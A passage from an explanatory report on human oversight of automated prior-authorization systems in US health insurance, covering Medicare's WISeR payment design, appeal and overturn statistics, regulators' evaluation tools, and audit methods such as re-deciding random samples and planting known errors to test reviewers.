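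The insurer also needs a way to work without the software, or nobody will be willing to stop it. The invented insurer's software approves 7,000 requests a week. If clinicians took over all of them at 20 minutes each, they would need more than 2,300 hours a week, or about 78 people doing nothing else. The insurer has 21 clinicians, who are already busy.

A narrower stop is manageable for a week or two, although waits would grow. Stopping a single rule that covers 300 requests a week would add 100 hours of review, and the 21 clinicians have about 130 hours to spare.

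For a wider stop, trained clerks could apply the same decision table by hand, since approvals under a written rule don't need a clinician. At five minutes each, 7,000 requests would take 583 hours, or about 20 people for the week. The insurer could borrow them from other departments. It could also approve requests below a modest price without review until the software is running again. None of this works if a predictive model has replaced the table, since a clerk can't calculate the model's score by hand. An insurer that relies on such a model needs to keep a written rule in reserve.

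Employees must not be worse off for stopping a rule. The insurer should exclude the lost time from their productivity figures and pay for the extra staff from a central budget instead of their team's. Some stops will turn out to be unnecessary, but if none do in a year, staff are probably waiting too long to act.

Regular drills show whether these arrangements work. Once a quarter, a manager could tell the reviewer on duty that a rule has failed, then time how long the software takes to stop using it and check that the waiting cases reach somebody's queue. It helps to hold some drills while the policy owner is on holiday. A rule that approves cheap tests is good for practice, because nobody is harmed if the fallback fails.

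### When pay works against authority

Cigna's monthly scorecards, EviCore's hourly quota and the nH Predict targets did not change doctors' and coordinators' formal powers. Even a mild target can put similar pressure on a reviewer without anyone telling her to refuse claims. A reviewer with 30 hours a week for cases has 390 hours in a quarter, enough for 1,170 cases at 20 minutes each. If she earns a bonus for finishing 1,500, she has less than 16 minutes per case, and she will make up the time by rushing the cases that need an hour.

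Queue length is a fair target for the operations manager, who can hire people or ask for a simpler rule, but a poor one for the reviewer, who can only work faster. If a policy owner's bonus depends on lower spending on vitamin D tests, a gap in the list that causes wrong denials will look like success. Paying her partly for finding and fixing mistakes, both wrong denials and wrong approvals, would give her a reason to look for them.

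Vendors' fees matter too, and every common way of charging rewards something besides accuracy.

| How the vendor charges | What earns it more | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|
| A share of savings | Refusals that stand | Doubtful requests lose |
| A fee for each review | More requests to review | Services need authorization without good reason |
| A fixed annual fee | Spending less on each review | Too few clinicians |
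| A fixed fee with deductions for wrong refusals and wrong approvals | Agreeing with whoever checks its work | The checker's own mistakes become the standard |

The last arrangement seems the least bad, provided that the insurer pays for enough checking. Medicare chose a share of savings for WISeR.

### How Medicare pays WISeR contractors

CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, launched the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and plans to run it until the end of 2031. In each state, a private company uses AI and clinicians to review selected services that CMS considers vulnerable to fraud and waste. Traditional Medicare has rarely used prior authorization, which is routine among private insurers (KFF, *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, 2026).

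Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a doctor can request authorization first, or treat the patient and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. The company normally has three days to decide a request, or two if a delay could endanger the patient. It must apply Medicare's existing coverage criteria. Before it refuses a request, which CMS calls "non-affirmation", its clinicians must conduct a medical review and "confirm" that the request does not meet those criteria.

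On paper, this divides the powers sensibly. Medicare writes the rules, the company runs them, a clinician takes part in refusals and CMS audits the results. The company earns nothing when it approves a request, however. For a refusal that stands, CMS calculates the fee as:

fee = *B* × (1 − *d*) × 25% × *m*

*B* is Medicare's average recent spending on the service in that area, excluding the patient's share. The discount *d* is the proportion of such claims that Medicare was already denying as medically unnecessary in 2025, so that the company isn't paid for savings Medicare would have made anyway. The quality multiplier *m* is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the company's score.

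If *B* is $20,000 for an implanted nerve stimulator and *d* is 5%, the company earns $4,750 for a refusal if its quality score is high and $4,275 if the score is as low as possible.

CMS defends this design partly by arguing that traditional Medicare, which pays for each service, often encourages unnecessary treatment. In the Federal Register (2025), it cited evidence that earlier prior authorization programmes had significantly reduced what it paid for the services they covered. In its press release, CMS (2025) also promised a faster process and protection for patients from unnecessary care. Another advantage of paying companies a share of savings is that taxpayers owe nothing to a company that finds no waste.

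CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* sets out safeguards against wrongful refusals. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to discuss each resubmission with a clinician, who under the guide must have expertise in the condition. The company pays to handle resubmissions but can earn only one fee per patient for a service, which CMS says encourages it to decide correctly the first time. It loses the fee if a resubmission within 120 days succeeds or if someone wins an appeal after the claim is denied. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment or remove a company from the programme.

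The cost of resubmissions is probably a weak deterrent. Suppose handling one costs the company $150, and *q* is the chance that a doctor gets a doubtful refusal reversed. On average, refusing gains the company (1 − *q*) × $4,750 and costs it *q* × $150, so the gain exceeds the cost unless *q* is above about 97%. This calculation leaves out the quality score, which affects all of the company's fees for the quarter. A fall from 85 to 84 reduces those fees by 5%, but a further fall to 60 doesn't reduce them any more. The audits and the threat of removal therefore have to provide most of the deterrence.

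Taking back fees after a successful appeal also doesn't cover refusals that nobody appeals. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, notes that doctors can appeal only after they have performed the service and submitted a claim. A surgeon would have to implant the stimulator knowing that Medicare will at first refuse to pay. If the patient goes without the stimulator instead, nobody can appeal and the company keeps its fee. CMS counts that refusal as money saved, whether or not the patient needed the stimulator.

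The required medical review, at least as the guide describes it, is also an approval design, because the clinician confirms a refusal. The guide sets no minimum time for the review and doesn't require the clinician to judge the request before seeing the software's conclusion. The guide also lets companies refuse requests for technical errors or insufficient documentation. Its payment criteria don't exclude these refusals, so a company could apparently earn a fee because a doctor left out a document and never resubmitted the request. According to CMS's shorter summary, though, the payment is for requests that don't meet coverage criteria.

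### What the first months of WISeR show

There is little public evidence from 2026, and most of it concerns delay. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, a report from Senator Maria Cantwell's office, describes longer waits for patients, using data that the Washington State Hospital Association collected from 16 hospitals. Neither source is neutral, since Cantwell opposes the programme and the hospitals lose money when Medicare refuses claims. The finding is still plausible, because the process previously had no such review and even a prompt one adds days.

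In June, lawmakers asked CMS for more complete figures, including the numbers of requests approved, refused and dismissed in each state, the main reasons for dismissal and the rate of appeals (Office of Representative DelBene, 2026). They also asked CMS to separate the company's decision time from the time taken to issue a tracking number, which doctors need for billing. Under CMS's guide, generating that number can take 24 to 36 hours, so a company could meet its own deadline while the doctor is still waiting. CMS doesn't appear to have published these figures.

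CMS could not settle the fees for January to March until doctors' deadline for resubmitting those requests passed on 28 July. It may pay companies half of their projected fees in advance, and it calculates that advance without the quality adjustment.

Medicare previously paid auditors contingency fees, and DLA Piper says this caused denials and a large backlog of appeals. The firm warns that WISeR could do the same if it creates similar incentives. A House bill introduced in December 2025, the Ban AI Denials in Medicare Act, would prohibit WISeR.

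One early sign points the other way. CMS requires companies to exempt doctors from review if they have submitted at least ten requests and the company has approved 90% of them, and it lets companies set a lower threshold. Virtix Health's *July WISeR Updates* (2026) announced exemptions at 80%. Virtix, one of the contractors, gave up some possible income by doing this, because a company can't earn fees from an exempt doctor's requests. But it also avoided the cost of reviewing many requests it would have approved, and those savings may have offset the lost fees.

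None of this shows whether the companies are refusing care that patients need. Refusal rates wouldn't show it either, because a high rate could mean that many requests were wasteful or that many refusals were mistaken. To find out, someone with no stake in the fees would have to reread a sample of the refused requests.

### Buying a system without losing command of it

An insurer that buys software can end up knowing as little about its own rules as UMR's client plans did, unless its contract gives it the powers listed in the table.

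First, the insurer should have the right to see the rules, including thresholds and any instructions given to a language model. Vendors reasonably want to protect their source code, but the insurer can do without the code if it can see what determines a patient's result. For a predictive model, the insurer should get the vendor's test results and permission to run its own test cases.

The policy owner also needs to be able to block updates. Except for urgent security fixes, a new version should run beside the old one until she approves it. But a vendor that serves 40 insurers can't maintain 40 versions indefinitely, so a workable compromise might be for the vendor to keep the old version available for 90 days. After that, an insurer that still objects could switch the function off and stop paying for it.

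The insurer should also keep its own copy of the logs for every claim, because a vendor may go out of business before a dispute over a claim is resolved.

Finally, the insurer has to be able to leave the vendor. Exit fees make this harder, and so do minimum-volume clauses, which are easier to overlook. If the insurer owes the vendor for 50,000 reviews a month whether or not it uses them, every suspension costs money and managers will hesitate to order one. The contract should waive the minimum during a suspension and require the vendor to help the insurer move to another system. The insurer also has to keep some staff who know how to decide claims without the product.

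Small insurers may not have the bargaining power to get all this. They could negotiate as a group, or buy software that can only approve or escalate claims. Such software couldn't deny a claim even after an unannounced update, though the update could still waste money or make patients wait longer.

### How many tools can one organisation oversee?

One insurer reportedly has about 1,000 uses of AI. Suppose 900 of them are low-risk and each needs 40 hours of testing and review a year, while the other 100 can affect whether a patient gets care and need 400 hours each. That comes to 76,000 hours a year, or the work of about 48 people, whom a large insurer can afford to employ.

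Giving each use enough attention is harder. With 1,000 uses, the board would need 167 hours a year to spend ten minutes on each. If each use changed twice a year, staff would have to assess eight changes every working day, some of which would affect other tools that depend on the same data. The board can therefore only govern uses in groups, and its oversight depends heavily on someone sorting them correctly. For example, a tool that summarises records may look like office software until reviewers start to rely on it when refusing claims.

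The board could cap the number of high-risk uses at what its policy owners can handle, so that the insurer has to pay for oversight before it adds a tool. If each owner can properly oversee ten uses and the insurer has eight owners, it can run 80. An 81st would have to wait until the insurer trains another owner or retires an old tool. Ten is a guess, and the right number will depend on how often the tools change.

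### The NAIC bulletin and evaluation tool

US state regulators have two NAIC instruments for examining these arrangements. One is a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, which roughly half the states have adopted, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*. The other is a set of questions for examiners, now called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, which twelve states began piloting in March 2026. *The NAIC AI Evaluation Tool Pilot Closes Next Month* (2026), a blog post from Monitaur, which sells AI governance software, lists the states as California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin.

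The Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance issued its version of the bulletin, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance*, in 2025. The office expects every insurer to have a written AI programme, run by senior managers who answer to the board or one of its committees. The programme should cover each system, including those from vendors, from design to retirement.

The draft of NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement* has four optional parts. Exhibit A covers the number of AI systems and models an insurer has for each function, Exhibit B covers governance, Exhibit C covers high-risk models and Exhibit D covers data. States have used the supplement in formal examinations and as a standalone questionnaire, according to Mondaq's *NAIC Summer Meeting Sharpens Focus On AI, Data, And Technology Governance* (2026). Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version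 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) describes a later draft, which NAIC's working group planned to present for adoption in November 2026.

Set against the table of powers, both instruments cover the top of the organisation better than the queue.

| Subject | Wisconsin's programme guidelines | What examiners can ask under the supplement |
|---|---|---|
| The board | Senior managers answer to it | What role do the board or management have? |
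| Ownership of rules | Insurers should consider chains of command and "decisional hierarchies" | Who maintains the AI programme? |
| Reviewers | More human involvement can justify lighter controls | Can they really reverse, modify or escalate a decision? (version 7.0) |
| Suspension | Nobody in particular has the power | How does the insurer evaluate whether a system should stay in use? (Exhibit B) |
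| Waiting cases | Not covered | How does the insurer find and resolve exceptions and errors? (Exhibit B) |
| Independent checks | Internal audit and independent decision-makers | Is validation independent of development? |
| Vendors | Audit rights and help with regulators' inquiries, "where appropriate and available" | How does the insurer learn of material changes? (version 7.0) |
| Pay and targets | Not covered | Did the insurer cut staff when it introduced the system? (Exhibit B) |

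Wisconsin lets insurers match their controls to the risk, taking into account how far people are involved in the final decision. This could backfire, because an insurer with a weak approval step could cite its doctors' signatures as a reason to test the software less. Version 7.0 partly closes that gap. Examiners are to consider whether reviewers have real authority and suitable qualifications and whether they actually override the software, and to request documents that support the insurer's answers.

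Version 7.0 may also create a gap in oversight. Regulators can now leave rule-based systems and deterministic algorithms out of the inquiry, on the grounds that rate filings, the documents in which insurers justify their prices, already provide enough oversight. That makes sense for a pricing formula, but a list like PxDx decides claims and wouldn't normally appear in a rate filing. The exclusion is optional, and regulators would do well not to grant it for any system that can refuse a claim.

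The question about staff cuts is a good one because an insurer that dismissed its reviewers when it adopted the software has no manual fallback. An examiner could learn more by also asking for the name of a person who can suspend a given rule today, the date somebody last did so, and the bonus plan for the people who review its refusals.

### Blame without power

Suppose the knee patient's insurer ends her rehabilitation on day twelve, and she goes home and falls. A reviewer signed the refusal after the software failed to extract a note that the patient lives alone. The reviewer had four minutes for the file and would have missed her target if she had looked for the note. The insurer retrains the reviewer and reports that it has dealt with the error, but the next reviewer still gets four minutes and an incomplete file.

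Investigators should ask what each person could have changed and what they would have risked by trying. The operations manager set the four minutes, and executives approved the target. The policy owner approved a rule that relied on the extraction, and the vendor may have changed the software without telling her. None of these people is named on the letter, but each had more power over the outcome than the reviewer did.

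That doesn't always clear the reviewer. If she had an hour and the complete record and didn't read it, the mistake is largely hers. A doctor who signs fifty denials in ten seconds knows she hasn't reviewed them, whatever her employer expects. But she may lose her job if she refuses to sign, so the insurer has to give her a safer way to object. She could return a file marked "unable to decide", with the reason, and the request would stay open while the operations manager found more time or the missing record. If many files came back this way, the board could also see where the process is failing.

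Giving reviewers the power to suspend rules creates a new risk of the same kind. After a scandal, an executive could point out that any of 21 clinicians might have stopped the software and none did. The protection for people who stop a rule should therefore also cover those who reasonably didn't, unless an agreed trigger had plainly occurred in front of them. The policy owner, who wrote the list of triggers, is responsible for any that were missing or badly set.

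## Checking whether people are in command

Under the latest draft of the NAIC's evaluation supplement, examiners can ask whether an insurer's reviewers override its software. An insurer might answer that reviewers change 1% of the software's conclusions. That could mean the software is nearly always right, or that reviewers approve whatever it concludes. Most other figures that claims departments collect are ambiguous in the same way.

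### What the usual measures show

| Measure | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Whether reviewers ever disagree with the software | A low rate fits accurate software and inattentive reviewers |
| Minutes per case | Whether anyone had time to read the record | A long time fits careful reading and a file left open over lunch |
| Share escalated | Whether the rules, the data or the threshold have changed | A low share fits good rules and software that decides too much |
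| Denial rate by rule version | Whether a new version refuses more of the same claims | If the claims differ too, a rise may only reflect different patients |
| Appeal rate | How many denials get a second look | A low rate fits fair denials and letters that patients can't follow |
| Overturn rate | What happens to people who challenge a denial | A high rate fits wrong denials and documents that arrived late |
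| Time from discovered fault to corrected rule | How fast the insurer acts on what it knows | A short time fits quick repairs and a clock that started late |

A reviewer who changes 10 of 1,000 proposed denials may have found every mistake if the software was wrong about 10 patients. If it was wrong about 150, she let at least 140 wrong denials through. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's consultation document *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) recommends counting how often reviewers reject an algorithm's result, but only as a "starting point for further investigation". According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) says decisions may legally count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs.

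A human-in-command system has no override rate for clinical cases, because the software doesn't propose a decision to override. The nearest equivalent is how often reviewers change their provisional judgement after seeing the software's output, together with the fact they give as the reason.

Averages can hide differences in how reviewers handle approvals and refusals. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives an example from hiring, in which a manager weighs up a successful candidate's score, profile and answers but rejects another with a click because of a low automated score. Similarly, a claims reviewer could spend 20 minutes on each of 80 approvals and ten seconds on each of 20 refusals, and her average would still be about 16 minutes. An insurer should therefore report times and override rates separately for each outcome. Very short times are the most informative, such as the reported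 1.2 seconds per PxDx denial, because nobody can read a medical record that fast.

Denial rates are hard to compare between insurers because each insurer chooses which services require prior authorization. In 2024 UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of prior authorization requests in Medicare Advantage and Elevance denied 4.2%, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). But Elevance received 3.0 requests per member and UnitedHealth 1.0, so both issued about 13 denials per 100 members. Centene, with 2.9 requests per member and a denial rate of 12.3%, issued about 36.

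An insurer can compare two versions of a rule most fairly by running both on the same claims. The comparison has to count partial approvals and refusals for missing paperwork. Otherwise, a new version could seem more generous when it has only moved patients from one kind of refusal to another.

The time taken to correct a fault depends on which events mark the start and end. In Robodebt, the government took about five years to stop relying on averaging alone if the count starts with the legal advice of November 2014, but only a few weeks if it starts with the Solicitor-General's advice. The count should start with the first reversal, complaint or staff warning that pointed to the fault, and end when the insurer has paid the people affected, not when a programmer changes the code. This measure still leaves out faults that nobody has found, so an insurer can score well on it without looking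 for faults.

### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

Appeal figures get the most public attention, and the best national ones come from Medicare Advantage. In 2023, insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million prior authorization requests. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of those denials and won at least partial reversals in 81.7% of the appeals, according to *KFF* (2025), the American Hospital Association's summary of KFF's analysis.

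That comes to about 374,000 appeals and 306,000 reversals. About 10% of all denials were reversed, and about 2.8 million were never appealed. Assuming every reversal corrected a mistake, the appeal data can only place the share of mistaken denials between about 10%, if all the unappealed denials were right, and about 98%, if they were all wrong.

About 80% of the appealed denials were wrong, but the unappealed ones may differ, so their error rate can't be inferred from that figure. As an illustration, two hypothetical insurers each issue 1,000 denials.

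| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 200 | 800 |
| Share of wrong denials that patients appeal | 48% | 12% |
| Share of correct denials that patients appeal | 3% | 12% |
| Appeals | 120 | 120 |
| Reversals, if every wrong denial is reversed on appeal | 96 | 96 |
| Published overturn rate | 80% | 80% |

Insurer A's patients mostly appeal when they have a good case, while insurer B's patients appeal more or less at random. The two insurers publish identical figures, even though B is wrong four times as often. Real patients are probably somewhere in between. A doctor will spend an hour on an appeal she expects to win, but she may not have the hour, and a frightened or confused patient with an excellent case may do nothing.

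A reversal also doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong on the evidence available at the time. If the surgeon's office forgets to attach the imaging report and sends it with the appeal, the second reviewer sees a different file. KFF makes this point about missing documents and adds that patients may have waited for care either way. The remedy depends on the cause of the reversal. A reviewer who misread a complete file may need more time or training, while an incomplete file suggests a fault in how the insurer requests documents. The insurer can tell these cases apart only if it records, for each reversal, whether the second reviewer relied on new evidence, read the same evidence differently or applied a different rule.

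In 2024 insurers denied 4.1 million requests. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers reversed 80.7% of those. The appeal rate was only 7.5% in 2019, but insurers have reversed more than 80% of appealed denials every year since. An earlier federal review of prior authorization and payment denials found an overturn rate of 75% for 2014 to 2016, according to AHA's *OIG* (2018). High overturn rates therefore predate current AI tools, so they can't by themselves show what effect those tools have had.

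### The 90% claim and the nursing-home figures

News reports and social media posts often say that nH Predict, NaviHealth's tool for forecasting rehabilitation stays, has a 90% error rate. HEALTH CARE un-covered traces the number to the complaint in *Lokken*, where it is the share of appeals that patients eventually won. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Together, these figures imply 20 appeals and 18 reversals for every 10,000 denials, and they give no information about the other 9,980 denials.

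The 0.2% is also doubtful. It matches the marketplace-plan figure in the Cigna suit, and if it came from the same source, it doesn't describe older people in rehabilitation. Even a reliable 90% would measure coverage decisions, which UnitedHealth says its doctors make. A forecasting tool's error rate would be a different measure, such as how often patients needed many more days than the tool projected.

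In June 2026, the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), which monitors Medicare, published better data on nursing homes. Its report, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The 19 companies reviewed insured 29.3 million people, about 86% of Medicare Advantage enrollees, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026). The companies denied 12% of the requests. Patients and doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials.

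NaviHealth handled half of all the requests and denied 14% of those, compared with 11% where insurers reviewed requests themselves. Insurers reversed 97% of the NaviHealth denials that were appealed. The inspectors counted these reversals whatever part software had played in the original decisions, but LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* treats the 97% as how often an "algorithm or AI tools get the decision wrong". The inspectors concluded only that some patients had at first been denied care they needed, and that the denials nobody appealed were a concern. Their figures concern admission, whereas Gene Lokken's insurer stopped paying in the middle of his stay.

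A companion report, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, makes it even harder to treat an overturn rate as an error rate. Insurers reversed 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation facilities, as AHA reported. The rehabilitation rate ranged from 14% to 86% across insurers. Patients appealed these denials more often, about a third of the time according to Healthcare Dive.

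| Care requested | Denials appealed | Appeals reversed | Reversals as a share of all denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | About 33% | 36% | About 12% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | About 33% | 43% | About 14% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% | About 17% |
| Any prior authorization, 2023 | 11.7% | 81.7% | About 10% |
| Any prior authorization, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | About 9% |

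The overturn rates range from 36% to 95%, but the last column varies much less. This may be because people appeal nursing-home denials only when the case is very strong, though the figures don't establish that.

AHIP, the insurers' trade association, objected to the reports. It said that some denials were administrative, for example because a facility was outside the plan's network, and that reversals often follow when a doctor's office supplies information missing from the first request (Becker's, *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings*). It also complained that the inspectors gave no reasons for the denials or the reversals (Connole, 2026, *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency*). That criticism is fair, and the insurers are well placed to supply the reasons because they have the files.

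UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed nursing-home denials, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. Whether the first decisions were wrong or the files were incomplete, patients almost always got something if they appealed and nothing if they didn't. An insurer with such a high reversal rate should reopen its unappealed denials without waiting to be asked.

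HHS OIG wants CMS to collect data on each request, including the type of service and the contractor that decided the request. CMS is piloting more detailed collection this year and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027, according to KFF. The data would show where denials cluster, but someone would still have to read files to find out which denials were wrong.

### Deciding a random sample again

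To estimate the error rate among all denials, the auditor draws a random sample from all of them, appealed or not, and has independent clinicians decide each case again. The clinicians need the right specialty, the full record and a fee that doesn't depend on their answers. They shouldn't know the original decision. They will soon guess it if every file is a denial, so the auditor should mix in approvals, which also need checking.

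Each clinician should decide twice, first using only the documents the insurer had on the original date, then adding anything that has arrived since. If her answer changes, the first reviewer may have judged correctly on an incomplete file, and the insurer needs to look at how it asks for documents.

If the clinicians find no errors in 300 denials, the true error rate is probably below about 1%. If 1% of denials were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. A higher error rate would make that even less likely, so the auditor can rule it out with 95% confidence. If the clinicians instead find 39 errors, the estimated error rate is 13%, with a range of roughly 9% to 17%.

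An audit sample with no errors can still miss a bad rule that affects few people. If one rule produces 0.2% of denials and is wrong every time, a random sample of 300 denials will include none of that rule's denials more than half the time. The auditor should therefore take extra cases from rules that are new, rarely used or unusually strict.

Clinicians also disagree with each other, so two of them should decide each case separately, with a third to settle differences. If the two clinicians disagree on 8% of cases, a 10% gap between them and the insurer's reviewers may be mostly ordinary disagreement. At 20 minutes a case, the two clinicians would need about 200 hours in total to decide 300 cases, which is a modest annual cost for a large insurer. The insurer must also reopen every denial that turns out to be wrong.

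Federal inspectors at HHS OIG re-examined a sample of denials that 15 insurers had issued between 1 and 7 June 2019, and found that 13% of the denied prior authorization requests had met Medicare's coverage rules (*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, 2022).

In the same year, insurers reversed more than 80% of the prior authorization denials that people appealed. Using that figure as the error rate would have overstated it about sixfold. But reversals amounted to only about 6% of all denials, so a count of the mistakes corrected on appeal would have missed around half of all mistakes.

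Eighteen percent of denied payment requests had met the rules, according to Connole (2026) in *95% of SNF Denials of Care by MA Plans Overturned, Says OIG*. Some insurers also cited insufficient documentation when denying requests whose files already contained enough. This weakens AHIP's explanation, since a reversal after "missing" documents arrive may still correct a mistake. The sample is from 2019, so it can't show how accurate insurers' decisions are today.

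### Planting known errors

A low error rate doesn't show that reviewers are paying attention. Accurate software would do well in a random sample even if they never opened a file, and the insurer would discover their inattention only when the software began to fail. To test whether reviewers would catch errors, the auditor can place conclusions she knows to be wrong among the real ones. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* reports that the Dutch authority recommends this kind of "mystery shopping", with deliberately misleading data or outputs. The authority issued its final guidelines in July 2025, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

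If reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, the detection rate is 40%. With so few cases, the true rate could be roughly 26% to 55%, and even at 55%, reviewers would miss nearly half of such errors.

The detection rate also makes the override rate easier to interpret. Suppose reviewers rightly change 30 of 1,000 proposed denials and catch 40% of planted errors. The software was then probably wrong about 75 times, and about 45 patients received wrong denials. Given the uncertainty in the detection rate, the number of patients wrongly denied is between about 25 and 85. This assumes that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones, which clinicians can check using the random sample. They should find that about 5% of the remaining 970 denials were wrong. If they find 15%, the planted errors were probably too easy to spot.

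A reviewer who rejected every conclusion would catch all 50 planted errors, so the auditor should also plant conclusions she knows are right and count how many the reviewers change. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task, in which people look for evidence that something has gone wrong. Tests of signal detection count both hits and false alarms, which here are the correct conclusions that reviewers change.

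The errors should resemble the ones the insurer fears, such as a therapist's note filed under the wrong patient, a rule that expired last month or a summary that omits a fall. In clinical cases, the auditor can plant a wrong fact, because a human-in-command system proposes no conclusion to falsify. For example, an extracted entry could state that the patient lives with her daughter when a nurse wrote that she lives alone. The auditor can also test the software as well as the people by submitting invented cases that no rule settles and counting how many the software escalates.

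The test must not harm patients. The auditor should use invented patients or disguised copies of closed cases, never a live request. The system has to block any resulting letter, payment or record change, and a second person should hold the list of planted cases in case the auditor is away. The extra work must not delay anyone either. For the invented insurer with 1,500 clinical cases a week, five planted cases a week would add less than two hours of work, and the auditor would have her 50 in ten weeks. Spreading them out also keeps reviewers from noticing a sudden rise in errors.

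Reviewers should know that the insurer plants errors to test them, but not when. With 21 clinicians and 50 planted errors, each clinician sees only two or three, which is far too few to judge anyone individually. If the overall score is poor, the insurer should check what information the reviewers could see and how long they had. If it disciplines a few clinicians who were unlucky, the rest will learn to look for planted errors rather than real ones.

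### Records for reconstructing one decision

An outside auditor should be able to choose any refusal and work out how it came about without relying on anyone's memory. For that she needs:

- the request and every attachment as they arrived, with dates, including documents that came later;
- each fact the software extracted, the page it came from, and whatever it marked as "not stated";
- the versions of the rule, its lists and any model, plus the instructions the model received and the passages it retrieved;
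- any score, the threshold in force that day, and the reason the software escalated the case;
- what the reviewer's screen showed, in order, and when;
- the pages she opened, the questions she asked and how long she spent;
- her provisional judgement, her final decision and her reasons in her own words;
- her name, specialty and authority, along with her caseload and targets at the time;
- the letter the patient received;
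- any appeal, new evidence, reversal, payment or rule change that followed.

The retrieved passages matter because, as Badagi and colleagues point out, a correct answer doesn't confirm that the software found the right evidence. It might have approved the knee patient's stay based on another patient's notes. The auditor can check a fixed rule's result by running the stored version on the stored facts. Rerunning a language model doesn't reliably reproduce its result, so the insurer also has to keep the model's original output.

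Screen times and page logs can prove that nobody opened the therapist's notes, but not that someone who opened them understood them. These records also reveal a lot about patients' health and employees' habits, so the insurer should restrict access to them and keep managers from using them as another productivity target.

Mello and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter of insurers disclose their use of AI to healthcare providers, and only half have a process for deciding when to tell patients. They want regulators to require insurers to disclose which tools they used, how they applied them and what results the tools produced.

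### A checklist

Bauer notes that job titles and training certificates, though easy to collect, are a poor proxy for a person's ability to overturn a result. An insurer also can't defend a refusal as a human decision just because a person designed the software. Under draft UK guidance, design alone isn't meaningful human involvement because it happens before any real decision, according to Inside Privacy. The auditor should choose the cases below herself and ask for the evidence for each.

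| Ask to see | Approval design | Human-in-command design |
|---|---|---|
| The first screen in a clinical case | A proposed outcome | The patient's record and an open question |
| When the reviewer recorded a judgement and when she first saw the software's output | The output came first | The judgement came first |
| What happens to ten invented cases that no rule settles | The software reaches ten conclusions | Ten undecided cases reach someone with authority to decide them |
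| What followed the last five reversed refusals | The insurer corrected five cases | The policy owner also checked the rule and looked for others it had affected |
| The last rule change that began with a reviewer's report | Nobody can find one | The report, the test results and the policy owner's signature |

The first three rows identify the design. The last two show whether people control the rules as well as the cases, which a careful insurer with an approval design might also manage. To find out whether either design works in practice, the auditor needs answers to some further questions:

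1. How long do refusals take, separately from approvals, and did the reviewer have the full record?
2. What did independent clinicians find when they decided a random sample again?
3. How many planted errors did reviewers catch, and how many correct conclusions did they change?
4. Who last suspended a rule, on what date, and what happened to the waiting cases?
5. Does anyone's pay or rating depend on speed, savings or agreement with the software?
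6. If the auditor asks two people separately who is responsible for a rule, do they name the same person?

The last question comes from a problem that Gaube and colleagues found when they applied their documentation template to a hiring system. Writing down the duties of the system's two official overseers revealed a risk that each would leave the responsibility to the other.

An insurer that shows its reviewers a proposed denial before they judge the claim has an approval design, even if it answers all six questions well. It may still treat patients better than an insurer with a human-in-command design whose clinicians have four minutes per file.
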